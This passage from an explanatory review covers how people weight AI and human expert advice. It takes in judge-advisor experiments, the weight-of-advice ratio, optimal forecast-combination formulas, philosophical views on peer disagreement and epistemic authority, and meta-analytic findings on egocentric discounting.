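# How people weight AI advice against human expert advice

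## What a judge-advisor experiment is and what it measures

Advice taking is the process by which a person combines other people's opinions with their own to reach an answer. Psychologists have measured it for decades with human advisors, and more recently with algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a homeowner might think a roof repair will cost about $4,000, while a builder says $6,000 and a chatbot says $5,000. To settle on one figure for the budget, the homeowner has to decide how far to move from $4,000 and whose estimate should count for more.

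Most research on that decision uses the judge-advisor experiment, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. In this design, a judge receives an opinion from an advisor, which may be a person or an AI system, and must give the final answer. The design represents decisions that one person makes with another's opinion, as when a patient consults a doctor or a manager consults an analyst. Earlier research had mostly missed these decisions because, as Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, studies of group decisions mostly looked at equal partners and studies of individual decisions left other people out.

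The judge first answers a question alone. The experimenter then shows the judge an advisor's answer, and the judge answers again. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger as a typical example. Undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea scrolls, saw another estimate for each, and then gave a final date. They earned 12 shekels (about $3.60) for taking part and one more for each estimate that was more accurate than average. They could not choose whether to see the advice or talk to the advisor.

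Treffenstädt notes that in many of these studies the "advisor" is a series of computer-generated numbers, or answers left over from an earlier experiment. Participants therefore can't talk with it as they would with a doctor or a chatbot. But this setup has a large advantage for comparing AI with people, because the experimenter can keep the advice fixed and change only the source label, meaning what participants read about who produced it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, did this with 202 people who guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds (the true figure was 164). Some read that an algorithm had computed it, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Because the advice was identical, its quality can't explain any difference in how the two groups responded.

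### The weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure the judge's response as a ratio, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge first says 40, the advisor says 60, and the judge ends at 46. The judge has moved 6 of a possible 20 units, so the weight on the advice is 6/20 = 0.30. A judge who stays at 40 gives the advice a weight of 0, one who moves to 60 gives it 1, and one who settles on 50 gives it 0.5. The final estimate is therefore a weighted average of the two opinions, here 0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 40 = 46. Judges mostly give advice less than half the weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Whether a particular weight is too low depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor each are.

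The ratio is easy to compute, but it can fall below 0 or above 1. A judge who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and retreats to 38 has a weight of −0.10, and one who overshoots to 64 has a weight of 1.20. Such cases are rare, perhaps under 5% by an estimate that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite, and researchers usually clip them. Logg and colleagues, for instance, set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping gives a judge who moved away from the advice the same weight as one who ignored it, which seems an unfortunate loss of information in research meant to detect aversion to AI.

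When the advice is close to the judge's first estimate, small changes in the final answer cause large changes in the weight. If the judge first says 40 and the advisor says 41, a final answer of 43 gives a weight of 3, and a final answer of 39 gives a weight of −1. Each one-unit change in the final answer shifts the weight by 1, compared with 0.05 if the advice were 60. If the advisor also says 40, the weight is undefined. Researchers therefore drop the closest cases, clip the weights, or do both.

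Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) show how much these choices can matter in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. Their 69 participants played a city manager who forecasts quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. In different rounds, the advice was labelled as coming from an "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), a "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert, but the researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance. They then summarised the same rounds in two ways.

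| Advice source | One weight fitted to all rounds | Weight of advice, averaged over participants |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Enterprise AI ranks highest by one calculation and lowest by the other because the two weight rounds differently. The fitted weight minimises squared errors, so each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the first estimate and the advice. A round with a gap of 100 therefore counts a hundred times as much as a round with a gap of 10, whereas the average counts them equally. The 95% interval for the enterprise AI's fitted weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79, which includes the fitted weights of both other sources, and none of the differences between the averages is statistically significant. Participants also met the sources in a fixed order and on different tasks. The results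 are best read as showing no reliable difference between the three sources, and reporting either column alone would have been misleading.

Comparing weights across studies also requires care because the weight a judge gives advice depends on how far it is from the judge's first estimate. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze and colleagues, 2015), people estimated the distances between European capitals and gave less weight to advice that was very near their first estimate or very far from it. Two experiments with similar judges could therefore report different weights only because their advice was at different distances from the first estimates. In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) propose replacing the ratio with regression weights, partly because, they argue,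 the ratio ties researchers to one experimental design.

### Declining, adopting and compromising

An average weight, even when measured well, may not describe any individual judge. Suppose ten judges all start with an estimate of 40 and see advice of 60. If all ten move to 46, the average weight is 0.30. If seven stay at 40 and three switch to 60, the average is also 0.30, but each judge's weight is either 0 or 1. Løhre and Halkjelsvik warn against treating the average as the typical judge's weight, because responses tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1.

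*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) sets out a two-stage model that accounts for the bunching. The judge first makes a quick choice to decline the advice (weight 0), adopt it (weight 1) or compromise. Only those who compromise go on to the more laborious second stage of working out how far to move. The average weight is then the share who adopt, plus the share who compromise multiplied by their average weight. If 40% decline, 10% adopt and 50% compromise at an average weight of 0.4, the overall average is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.4, which is again 0.30.

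A source label could change any of those parts. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than to the same advice labeled as coming from a person, an effect they named algorithm appreciation. Himmelstein and Budescu applied their model to those data and found the effect in the first stage. Both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt the algorithm's number outright, and the preference did not come from people who compromised moving further toward the advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) similarly separates whether people respond to advice at all from how they then combine it with their own view. In its tasks on art, cities and census data, participants changed their first answer more often for advice from an AI, but in its task on detecting sarcasm, they did so more often for advice from humans.

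*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of the two-stage approach, fitting a two-stage model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor experiments. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the mix varied a great deal, both between studies and between people, and in some studies more responses declined the advice than compromised with it. The same low average weight may therefore come from many people who didn't change their estimates at all in one experiment, and from many who each moved a little in another. Getting people to make better use of good advice would presumably require different methods in the two cases.

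### When the task is a choice

A doctor deciding whether to operate cannot move 30% of the way toward the advice. For decisions like this, researchers often count how many of the judge's final answers match the advisor's. Treffenstädt points out that this count is crude unless the judge makes many decisions. More seriously, it ignores whether the advice was good. Including that gives four cases, since the judge's answer may or may not match the advice, and the advice may be good or bad.

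| | Judge accepts the advice | Judge rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. The idea also applies to numerical estimates, where over-reliance means giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants and under-reliance means giving it less.

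An invented example shows why a high acceptance rate is no evidence of good judgement. An AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Ann accepts all 100 answers, so she scores 80 and over-relies on the AI 20 times, once for each wrong answer. Ben accepts the 80 right answers, rejects the 20 wrong ones, and scores 100. Carl also accepts 80 answers, but he picks them blindly and accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. He scores 68, because he also gets credit for the 4 wrong answers he happened to reject. Ben and Carl have the same acceptance rate, but only Ben distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Carl also scores lower than Ann, who accepted every answer without evaluating it.

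Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure distinguishes Ben from Carl. The 22 were also the better studies, because the review excluded any that reported only such measures.

The four cases also count some agreement as reliance. If a judge already had the right answer and then sees the AI give the same one, the case is classed as "appropriate reliance" even though the judge didn't rely on anything. About half of the 22 studies address this by looking only at cases where the judge's first answer differs from the AI's. They then compute how often judges who started wrong switch to right advice, and how often judges who started right reject wrong advice. Both rates require a first answer given before the advice appears, which 20 of the 22 studies collect.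 When an experiment shows the AI's answer from the start, researchers can't tell whether it persuaded the judge or the judge would have given the same answer anyway.

### What the AI is up against

Whether people prefer or distrust algorithms depends on what the algorithm is compared with. Studies have used at least four different comparisons, and summaries of the field often don't distinguish between them.

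Some experiments make the judge's own opinion the alternative to the AI's advice. In studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants chose whether to rely on an algorithm's forecast or a human's, which in some versions was their own. People who choose their own forecast may look averse to algorithms. Logg and colleagues object that people also discount advice from other humans, so the choice might reflect overconfidence rather than a particular dislike of algorithms.

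So they compared the algorithm with a human advisor. In most of their experiments, though, the human advice came from another participant or was the average answer from a crowd of earlier participants (275 in one case, 48 in another). A preference for an algorithm over strangers with no special knowledge does not show how people would weight its advice against a cardiologist's.

The comparison with a human expert matters most for medicine or law, but it is the hardest to interpret. Logg and colleagues note that there is no clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves. If patients follow a doctor more readily than a computer, they may be prejudiced against computers, or they may correctly think that the doctor knows more. Presenting identical advice under both labels removes any real difference in quality, but people still have beliefs about the quality of each advisor, and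 those beliefs may be reasonable.

Finally, comparing advice with no advice at all tests whether advice makes people more accurate. This requires a control group that answers twice without help, since a second look at a question may improve the answer by itself. In the first part of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, the average error fell from 69.4 before advice to 45.6 after it. Without such a control group, they rightly do not credit the whole fall to the advice.

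### What people say and what they do

A questionnaire measures trust, which is an attitude, but not reliance, which is a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis write that the two can differ, since people may have to use a system they do not much trust, or may trust one highly because it tends to agree with them.

Experiments that measure both which advice people prefer and how much it influences them find that the two differ. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, had people forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in a second study they preferred a hybrid of the two for everything. These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was, which depended mainly on how far it was from the judge's own forecast and how confident the advisor was compared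 with the judge. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments in which people had to choose an advisor before seeing any advice. They tended to choose the hybrid when it was available, but those who did revised their forecasts no differently from people who chose another source.

Seeking advice is another separate behaviour, which the standard design doesn't measure because the advice is shown automatically. In another part of their experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri made participants type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. With a four-character code, participants obtained the advice in 50.7% of rounds. With a ten-character code and an eight-second limit, they obtained it in 19.6% of rounds, and more than half of the attempts failed. Twenty of the 69 participants didn't obtain it in any of the ten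 rounds, so the weight they gave the advice can't be calculated.

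## How much weight advice deserves in theory

Researchers can call a weight of advice too low only if they know the right weight. The usual answer comes from economic forecasting. In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out how to combine two forecasts so that the combination has the smallest possible errors. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the more than fifty years of research that followed. A judge who has an estimate and a piece of advice faces the same problem of how to combine them.

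### The best weight for two estimates

Suppose that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions. Let σj be the typical size of the judge's errors and σa the typical size of the advisor's (strictly, the standard deviations). Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and close to 1 if the judge and the advisor tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. A judge who gives the advice a weight of w mixes the two errors in the same proportions as the two estimates, so the expected squared error is

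(1 − w)²σj² + w²σa² + 2w(1 − w)ρσjσa

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)σj² + 2wσa² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσjσa = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight, w*:

w* = (σj² − ρσjσa) / (σj² + σa² − 2ρσjσa)

If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, w* is 0.5 at any correlation between their errors below 1. Most claims that people discount advice use 0.5 as the benchmark. The correlation only affects how much the judge gains. Two people with a typical error of 10 can reduce it to 7.1 by averaging if their errors are independent, but only to 9.5 if the correlation is 0.8.

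Now suppose the advisor is twice as accurate, with σj = 10, σa = 5 and ρ = 0.3. The numerator is 100 − 15 = 85 and the denominator is 100 + 25 − 30 = 95, so w* is about 0.89. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) at several weights.

| Weight on the advice | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 10.0 |
| 0.30 | 7.6 |
| 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.89 (best) | 4.9 |
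| 1 (adopt it) | 5.0 |

The judge's own opinion still deserves a little weight here, because it contains some information that the advisor's doesn't. Compared with using the best weight, adopting the advice outright raises the error by only about 0.1, while weighting the two opinions equally raises it by 1.3. A weight of 0.30 is a much bigger mistake with this advisor than with an equal, independent one. The judge's error is 7.6 in both cases, but the best weight would reduce it to 4.9 with this advisor and only to 7.1 with the equal one.

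The best weight is greater than 1 when ρ is larger than σa/σj, which in the example means a correlation above 0.5. At ρ = 0.8, w* is 1.33, so a judge who first said 40 and then heard 60 should end near 67. In *Too similar to combine?*, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain that when two forecasts usually miss on the same side and one misses by more, the truth is likely to be beyond the better forecast, on the side away from the worse one.

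Few judges should try to use weights below 0 or above 1. Radchenko and colleagues show that the best weight is very unstable when the judge and the advisor are similarly accurate and their errors are highly correlated. For example, if the judge's typical error is 10 (σj = 10) and the errors correlate at ρ = 0.95, an advisor with a typical error of 9 deserves a weight of 1.45, and one with a typical error of 11 deserves −0.38. Judges don't know an advisor's accuracy that precisely. Still, because the best weight can exceed 1, an experimenter can't assume that a judge who overshoots the advice has made a mistake.

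### Averaging or choosing

In practice judges don't know σj, σa or ρ, and have to use rougher methods. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared averaging the two estimates with choosing whichever source seems better. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) summarises Soll and Larrick's account, the PAR model. The letters stand for the probability of detecting who is more accurate, the difference in ability, and the redundancy of the two estimates, meaning how far they contain the same information.

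Averaging two estimates does no worse, in expectation, than picking one at random, and it does better whenever the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. *Intuitions about combining opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) calls estimates on opposite sides of the truth "bracketing". If the truth is 50 and the estimates are 40 and 56, their average of 48 is off by only 2, while the estimates are off by 10 and 6. If the estimates are 40 and 46, both are too low, and their average is off by 7, which is the average of their two errors.

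Relying on the more accurate of two sources can beat averaging them, but only if their accuracy differs enough. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that, for independent errors, one source's error variance must be more than three times the other's, which means a typical error about 1.7 times as large. When the errors are correlated, a smaller difference is enough, because averaging cancels less of the error. The required ratio of typical errors falls to about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.1 at 0.8.

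Those figures are for a judge who knows which source is better. A judge who has to guess might pick the wrong one. The next table uses the same typical errors of 10 and 5, and shows how often the judge would have to identify the better source for choosing to have a lower expected squared error than averaging.

| Correlation of errors | Typical error after averaging | How often the judge must pick the better source |
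|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 65% |

If two sources make independent errors, a judge who picks the better source nine times out of ten would still do better to average their estimates, even when one source is twice as accurate as the other. This is a strong argument for averaging when two strangers disagree, but a weaker one when one source is an AI system with a published record on the same task, because the judge can look up which source is better.

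Bednarik and Schultze add an option that Soll and Larrick left out, weighting the two estimates by a rough guess at their relative accuracy. They assume independent errors and a judge who misjudges the ratio of the two error variances by some factor. Suppose that factor is three, in the judge's own favour. If the judge's typical error is 10 and the advisor's is 5, the judge gives the advice a weight of 0.57 instead of the ideal 0.80, and ends with an error of 5.2. Averaging would have given 5.6 and choosing 5.0, so the misjudgement does little harm. But if the advisor's typical error is 7.1, the same judge wrongly believes that they are the more accurate of the two. Choosing then leaves them with an error of 10, while averaging gives 6.1 and weighting gives 6.6, because weighting still uses the better estimate.

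Professional forecasters have run into the same problem on a larger scale. *Forecast combinations* describes a "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple averages often beat weights that should in theory be better. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports Smith and Wallis's argument that estimating the weights adds errors, which can outweigh the benefit when the best weights are close to equal. The puzzle therefore supports a weight of 0.5 for advisors of roughly similar skill, but gives no reason to average with one who is plainly much better.

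### Private information, bias and motives

The formula combines the two estimates without adjusting either one first. But a judge may know something that the advisor doesn't, usually called private information. Take the homeowner who expected a roof repair to cost $4,000 and heard $6,000 from a builder. If the homeowner has $1,000 worth of spare shingles that the builder doesn't know about, the homeowner should lower the builder's figure to $5,000 before deciding how far to move toward it.

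In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga calls an advisor an "expert" if you should simply adopt their probability, and a "guru" if you should adopt the probability they would have after learning your extra information. In his example, a weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. However good the forecaster is, you should adopt the probability they would give if they knew about the seeding, not 5%.

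With a chatbot, the user can often type in the missing fact and ask again. Lange (2025) recommends this in *Epistemic Deference to AI* and warns that people may wrongly assume a system with a strong record has already taken their reasons into account. It is better to supply the fact without one's own conclusion. According to *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Soll et al., 2026), advice improves accuracy most when advisors judge independently, yet people sometimes tell advisors their own preliminary conclusion first. An advisor who drifts toward that conclusion will share more of the person's errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the conclusion is right.

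Bias can also change how much weight advice deserves. Yaniv (2012) treats an estimate as the truth plus random error plus a constant bias, and averaging reliably reduces only the random error. A judge who knows that an advisor always quotes 10% too high can correct the quote and then weight it as before. If the judge knows roughly how large the bias is but not its direction, the squared bias is added to the denominator of the formula, which lowers the weight. In the worked example, a bias of 5 lowers the best weight from 0.89 to 0.71, and a bias of 10 lowers it to 0.44. If both sources have the same bias, no weighted average of them removes it.

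Doubts about motives are harder to put into a formula, because a self-interested advisor's errors depend on what the advisor stands to gain. A builder who wants the job has a reason to find damage, so the builder's opinion that a roof is fine deserves more weight than an opinion that it needs repairs. Giving all of the builder's advice the same weight would ignore this difference. An AI system may have no interests of its own, but the company that runs it does, so a shopping assistant's recommendations seem to call for the same caution as a salesperson's.

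### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have debated much the same problem, mostly about beliefs rather than numbers. Elga defends the equal weight view, which holds that when an epistemic peer disagrees with you, you should think you are no more likely to be right than they are. An epistemic peer is someone you consider as likely as yourself to be right if the two of you disagree.

In his main argument, Elga imagines that you and a friend you consider a peer judge who won each of a long series of horse races, and nobody tells you the real results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own verdict each time you disagreed, then after enough disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge without having checked a single result. Elga thinks this is absurd, and it does seem to be.

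One rival, the extra weight view, allows people to favour their own assessment because it is theirs. People who egocentrically discount advice from their equals are applying this view in practice, and the horse race example is a good argument against it. Another rival, the right-reasons view, holds that whoever read the evidence correctly may keep their opinion. It may be right about who was reasonable, but it gives little guidance to two people who each think they read the evidence correctly.

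Critics also object that equal weight would force people to suspend judgement on nearly every controversial question, since intelligent friends disagree about most of them. Elga replies that such friends are rarely peers in his sense. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate usually disagree about many related questions too, so each already thinks the other unreliable on the subject. This answers the objection, but it also lets opposing camps discount each other indefinitely. Weatherson (2013) objects in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that some peers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who accepts it would have to become less confident in it.

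Under the refined version of the equal weight view, people should ask how likely they would have been to be right, as judged before they thought the question through and given the circumstances of the disagreement. Despite the view's name, this doesn't always mean splitting the difference. If two friends divide a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably trust the $28, because answers that look absurd are usually wrong. The same rule covers advisors who are better or worse than oneself. Its main conclusion therefore matches the statistical one, that relative reliability should determine the weight.

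### Deference to authorities

A patient is not a doctor's peer, and some philosophers think patients shouldn't weigh the doctor's opinion against their own at all. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, argues that an authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces one's other reasons. Philosophers call this preemption. The other reasons still exist but no longer count toward the conclusion, much as a driver who stops at a red light doesn't weigh the law against being late.

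Lackey (2018) sets out the main case for preemption, the track record argument, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose a layperson is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an authority on 90%, with independent errors. A layperson who sides with their own answer in half of the disagreements will be right 80% of the time, while one who always follows the authority will be right 90% of the time. Zagzebski compares this with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials and are right only 62.5% of the time.

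Lackey answers that always following an authority doesn't require preemption. Someone could weigh all the evidence and find that the authority's word always outweighs the rest. She also thinks there are better policies, such as following the authority except when one knows it is wrong. Zagzebski grants that a patient should stop trusting a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. But Lackey asks how the prescription could seem outrageous to a patient who had set aside everything else they knew about pills.

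The worked example suggests that both sides are partly right. Raz assumes that the layperson has no other relevant information, and in that case always deferring on yes-or-no questions is the best policy. For numerical estimates, adopting the advice completely is best only when ρ equals σa/σj, because the judge's estimate then adds nothing to the advisor's. Otherwise the judge's estimate deserves some weight, although if the advisor is much better, that weight may be so small that ignoring it hardly matters on average. Ignoring it does matter in unusual cases where the judge has private information or the advice is wildly wrong.

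Defenders of preemption have tried to answer those cases. *Preemptive Authority* argues that some outrageous expert judgements are true, so outrageousness alone is no reason to reject them, and that preemption still lets laypeople reject some of the false ones. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises the worry that an expert could exploit people's deference. Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption and argues that it would not leave people defenceless against predatory experts.

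Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisors and weigh their testimony with the other evidence. Jurors do this when each side in a trial calls its own expert. They can consider how well each expert explains things and answers challenges, even if they can't tell directly who is more reliable. This test is sensible for human experts, who often need real knowledge to explain something clearly. It seems less useful for chatbots, which can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

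Scholars also disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine epistemic expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026) respond to a similar argument in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the point was to call AI a possible source of authority and trust, not an expert. Zagzebski's theory allows for this. Baril notes in a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the theory counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, while testimony from a person also requires trust in the speaker's sincerity. The dispute doesn't seem to matter much for the narrower question of how much weight an estimate deserves, because the formula depends only on the size of the errors and how far they overlap.

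### When the expert and the AI disagree

Suppose a doctor recommends an operation, an AI system advises against it, and the patient has no medical knowledge. On Elga's view, the patient should estimate how likely each is to be right when they disagree on this kind of question, before considering the arguments for this operation. If the doctor is right on 80% of such questions and the AI on 90%, with independent errors, only the AI is right on 18% of questions (0.9 × 0.2) and only the doctor on 8% (0.1 × 0.8). The AI is therefore right in about 69% of their disagreements, so the patient should lean toward its advice, but with much less than 90% confidence.

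Preemption is less helpful. As Lackey points out, if the doctor and the AI are both authorities, each opinion is supposed to replace the patient's other reasons, so the patient can't weigh one against the other. A defender could reply that only the more reliable source counts as the authority, but the patient would then have to judge which one that is and, if it is the AI, disregard the doctor's dissent. That dissent still matters, because a 31% chance that the doctor is right may well justify another test before the patient refuses surgery.

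Lackey proposes treating both opinions as evidence, which lets the patient ask for reasons and show each advisor the other's objections. Lange applies a similar view to AI. He thinks people should defer by default to a system that has proven superior, but hold back if the question is outside the system's validated domain, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if it probably missed something they know, or if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees. So a patient has reason to pause if the doctor who disagrees with the AI has a similar record, or examined the patient and found something the AI wasn't told. The patient has much less reason to pause if the doctor has the same information as the AI and a much worse record.

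### When 0.5 is the wrong benchmark

According to Bednarik and Schultze, a weight of 0.5 is correct when the judge and the advisor are known to be equally good, or when they come from the same population and nobody has useful information about which is better. These conditions fit an experiment in which one student receives another student's estimate, but not a layperson consulting a cardiologist, or the reverse.

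With the better advisor in the worked example, a judge who moves exactly halfway looks rational by the usual benchmark of 0.5, yet ends with an error of 6.2 when 4.9 was possible. If the two are swapped, so that the judge's typical error is 5 and the advisor's is 10, the best weight falls to 0.11. Moving halfway then gives an error of 6.2, which is worse than the 5.0 the judge would get by ignoring the advice. Even a weight of 0.30 gives an error of 5.2. A judge who uses that weight is discounting advice by the 0.5 benchmark, but over-relying on it by the definition that depends on accuracy.

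An observed weight of 0.30 can be a serious under-use of a good AI system or an over-use of a bad one. To tell which, researchers need to measure how accurate the judge and the advisor are on the task and, ideally, how correlated their errors are. They also need to report what the judge knew about the advisor. If an experimenter knows that the advisor is excellent but tells participants only that the advice came from "an algorithm", giving the advice little weight may make participants less accurate but still be reasonable.

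## Experiments with human advisors: discounting and credibility

Long before AI gave advice, psychologists found that people give advice too little weight. When an advisor is about as accurate as they are, people typically move their estimates about a third of the way toward the advice, when they should move halfway. Any claim about how people weight AI advice needs this baseline, because someone who moves 30% of the way toward a chatbot's estimate might have moved no further toward a person's.

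### The founding experiments

Harvey and Fischer reported one of the earliest of these experiments in *Taking Advice* (1997). They gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a judgement task, then tested them without feedback but with advice available. People took more advice from advisors who had more experience than they did, and the amount depended on the size of the gap. But even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious. The formula for the best weight considers only accuracy, so an expert who moves toward a novice's guess out of politeness may be giving it too much weight.

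*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) centers on egocentric discounting and on how people judge an advisor's reputation. Three studies measured the weight people gave advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. People discounted advice egocentrically, giving it less weight than their own opinions. They also formed a view of an advisor quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

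Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, puts the shift toward the advice in Harvey and Fischer's experiment at about 20–30% and reports a similar result of his own. He had 30 undergraduates estimate the dates of historical events. For each event, a computer picked another student's estimate at random from a pool of 50 to serve as advice. The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5.

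The advisors in that study were slightly more accurate than the judges, with an average error of about 50 years against 56. If their errors were independent, the formula would give a best weight of roughly 0.56. Yaniv used the true dates to work out the best weight for each question, and these averaged 0.44. A weight of 0.27 was too low by either standard, but the students lost little accuracy as a result. Most of the benefit came from considering the advice at all, which reduced their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3–6%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

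Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people typically shifted their estimates around 30% of the way toward the advice. They also found that people often did not combine their own estimate with the advisor's, and would have been more accurate if they had given the advice more weight.

### The pooled estimate

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.42. This is higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 that earlier reviews usually gave, but below 0.5.

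What participants knew about the advisor made the clearest difference. Bailey and colleagues sorted the results by whether the advisor's description suggested low quality (a "novice"), neutral quality (another participant) or high quality (an expert or the average of many people). They also checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish some results more readily than others. One method, trim and fill, estimates which results are missing and recalculates the average with them included.

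| How the experimenters described the advisor | Average weight | Average after trim and fill |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 32% | 29% |
| Neutral | 37% | 36% |
| High quality | 48% | 41% |

The correction reduces the advantage of a good description from 11 percentage points to 5. The correction is only a rough guide, because a separate test showed significant signs of publication bias in the whole set of studies but not in any of the three groups. Still, both checks suggest that people discount advice somewhat more than the published average implies.

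The gap between low-quality and neutral advisors is less certain. It was just significant in the main model (p = 0.037), but Bailey and colleagues conclude in their discussion that the two weights did not differ. They suggest that people treat an unknown advisor much like a poor one because they worry more about bad advice than they hope for good advice. Or people may be reluctant to ignore even a self-declared novice, as Harvey and Fischer found.

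A weight of 48% for high-quality advice is close to equal weighting, but an expert who is twice as accurate as the judge should get 80% if their errors are independent. So although people give experts more weight than strangers, they may fall further short of the weight that experts deserve.

Bailey and colleagues emphasise that the perceived quality of advice predicted how much weight judges gave it, while its actual accuracy did not. This is partly to be expected, because judges can respond only to what they know, but it means that a misleading description can make people follow a bad advisor or neglect a good one. The evidence about accuracy is thinner than the evidence about descriptions. Bailey and colleagues could code accuracy for only 35% of the results, so they left it out of their combined model. When they tested it alone, however, it did predict how much weight judges gave the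 advice.

When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward advice about quantities with one correct answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% of the way toward advice about subjective or uncertain quantities, such as stock forecasts and ratings of a service. They may have felt less sure of their own view on the second kind of question, or thought that the best answer to a question of opinion is whatever most people think. People therefore do not always discount advice, and they may discount it least on the questions for which they most often want it.

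Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' country did not predict how much weight participants gave to advice. The result for age applies mostly to adults between 18 and 65, because only two studies included people under 18 and only one included people over 65. In the study with people over 65, adults with an average age of about 72 gave advice on rental prices a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for students.

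The average of 0.39 is a poor guide to any single experiment. Sampling error accounted for less than 1% of the variation between results. The rest came from real differences between studies and between conditions within the same study, and the description of the advisor explains only part of those differences.

### Reasons, anchors and overconfidence

Yaniv proposes that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. A student who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember something about a war or a ship, but sees only the date 1830 from the advisor. In his study, the half of the students with more accurate first estimates gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. This fits the theory, since people who know more can recall more evidence for their own answer. But it would also fit a simpler explanation, that people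 have a rough idea of how good they are and weight advice accordingly.

A better test separates the reasons for an opinion from the belief that it is one's own. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments that did this by secretly switching people's answers. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw their own answers again beside another person's and could revise them. On one or two questions, the answer attributed to the other person was really the participant's own. For instance, someone who had said 65 for Brazil in the first experiment would read that they had said 76 and that another participant had said 65.

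Participants did not return to their real answer and give the supposed advice a weight above 0.5, which they should have done if people weight opinions by the reasons they can recall. The table shows results for participants who said afterwards that they had not noticed a switch.

| Experiment | Participants | Weight on real advice | Weight on their own answer, labelled as advice |
|---|---|---|---|
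| 1. A made-up number replaces their answer | 76 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2. Their answers to two questions change places | 84 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. As in 2, with each number lowered by one | 33 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
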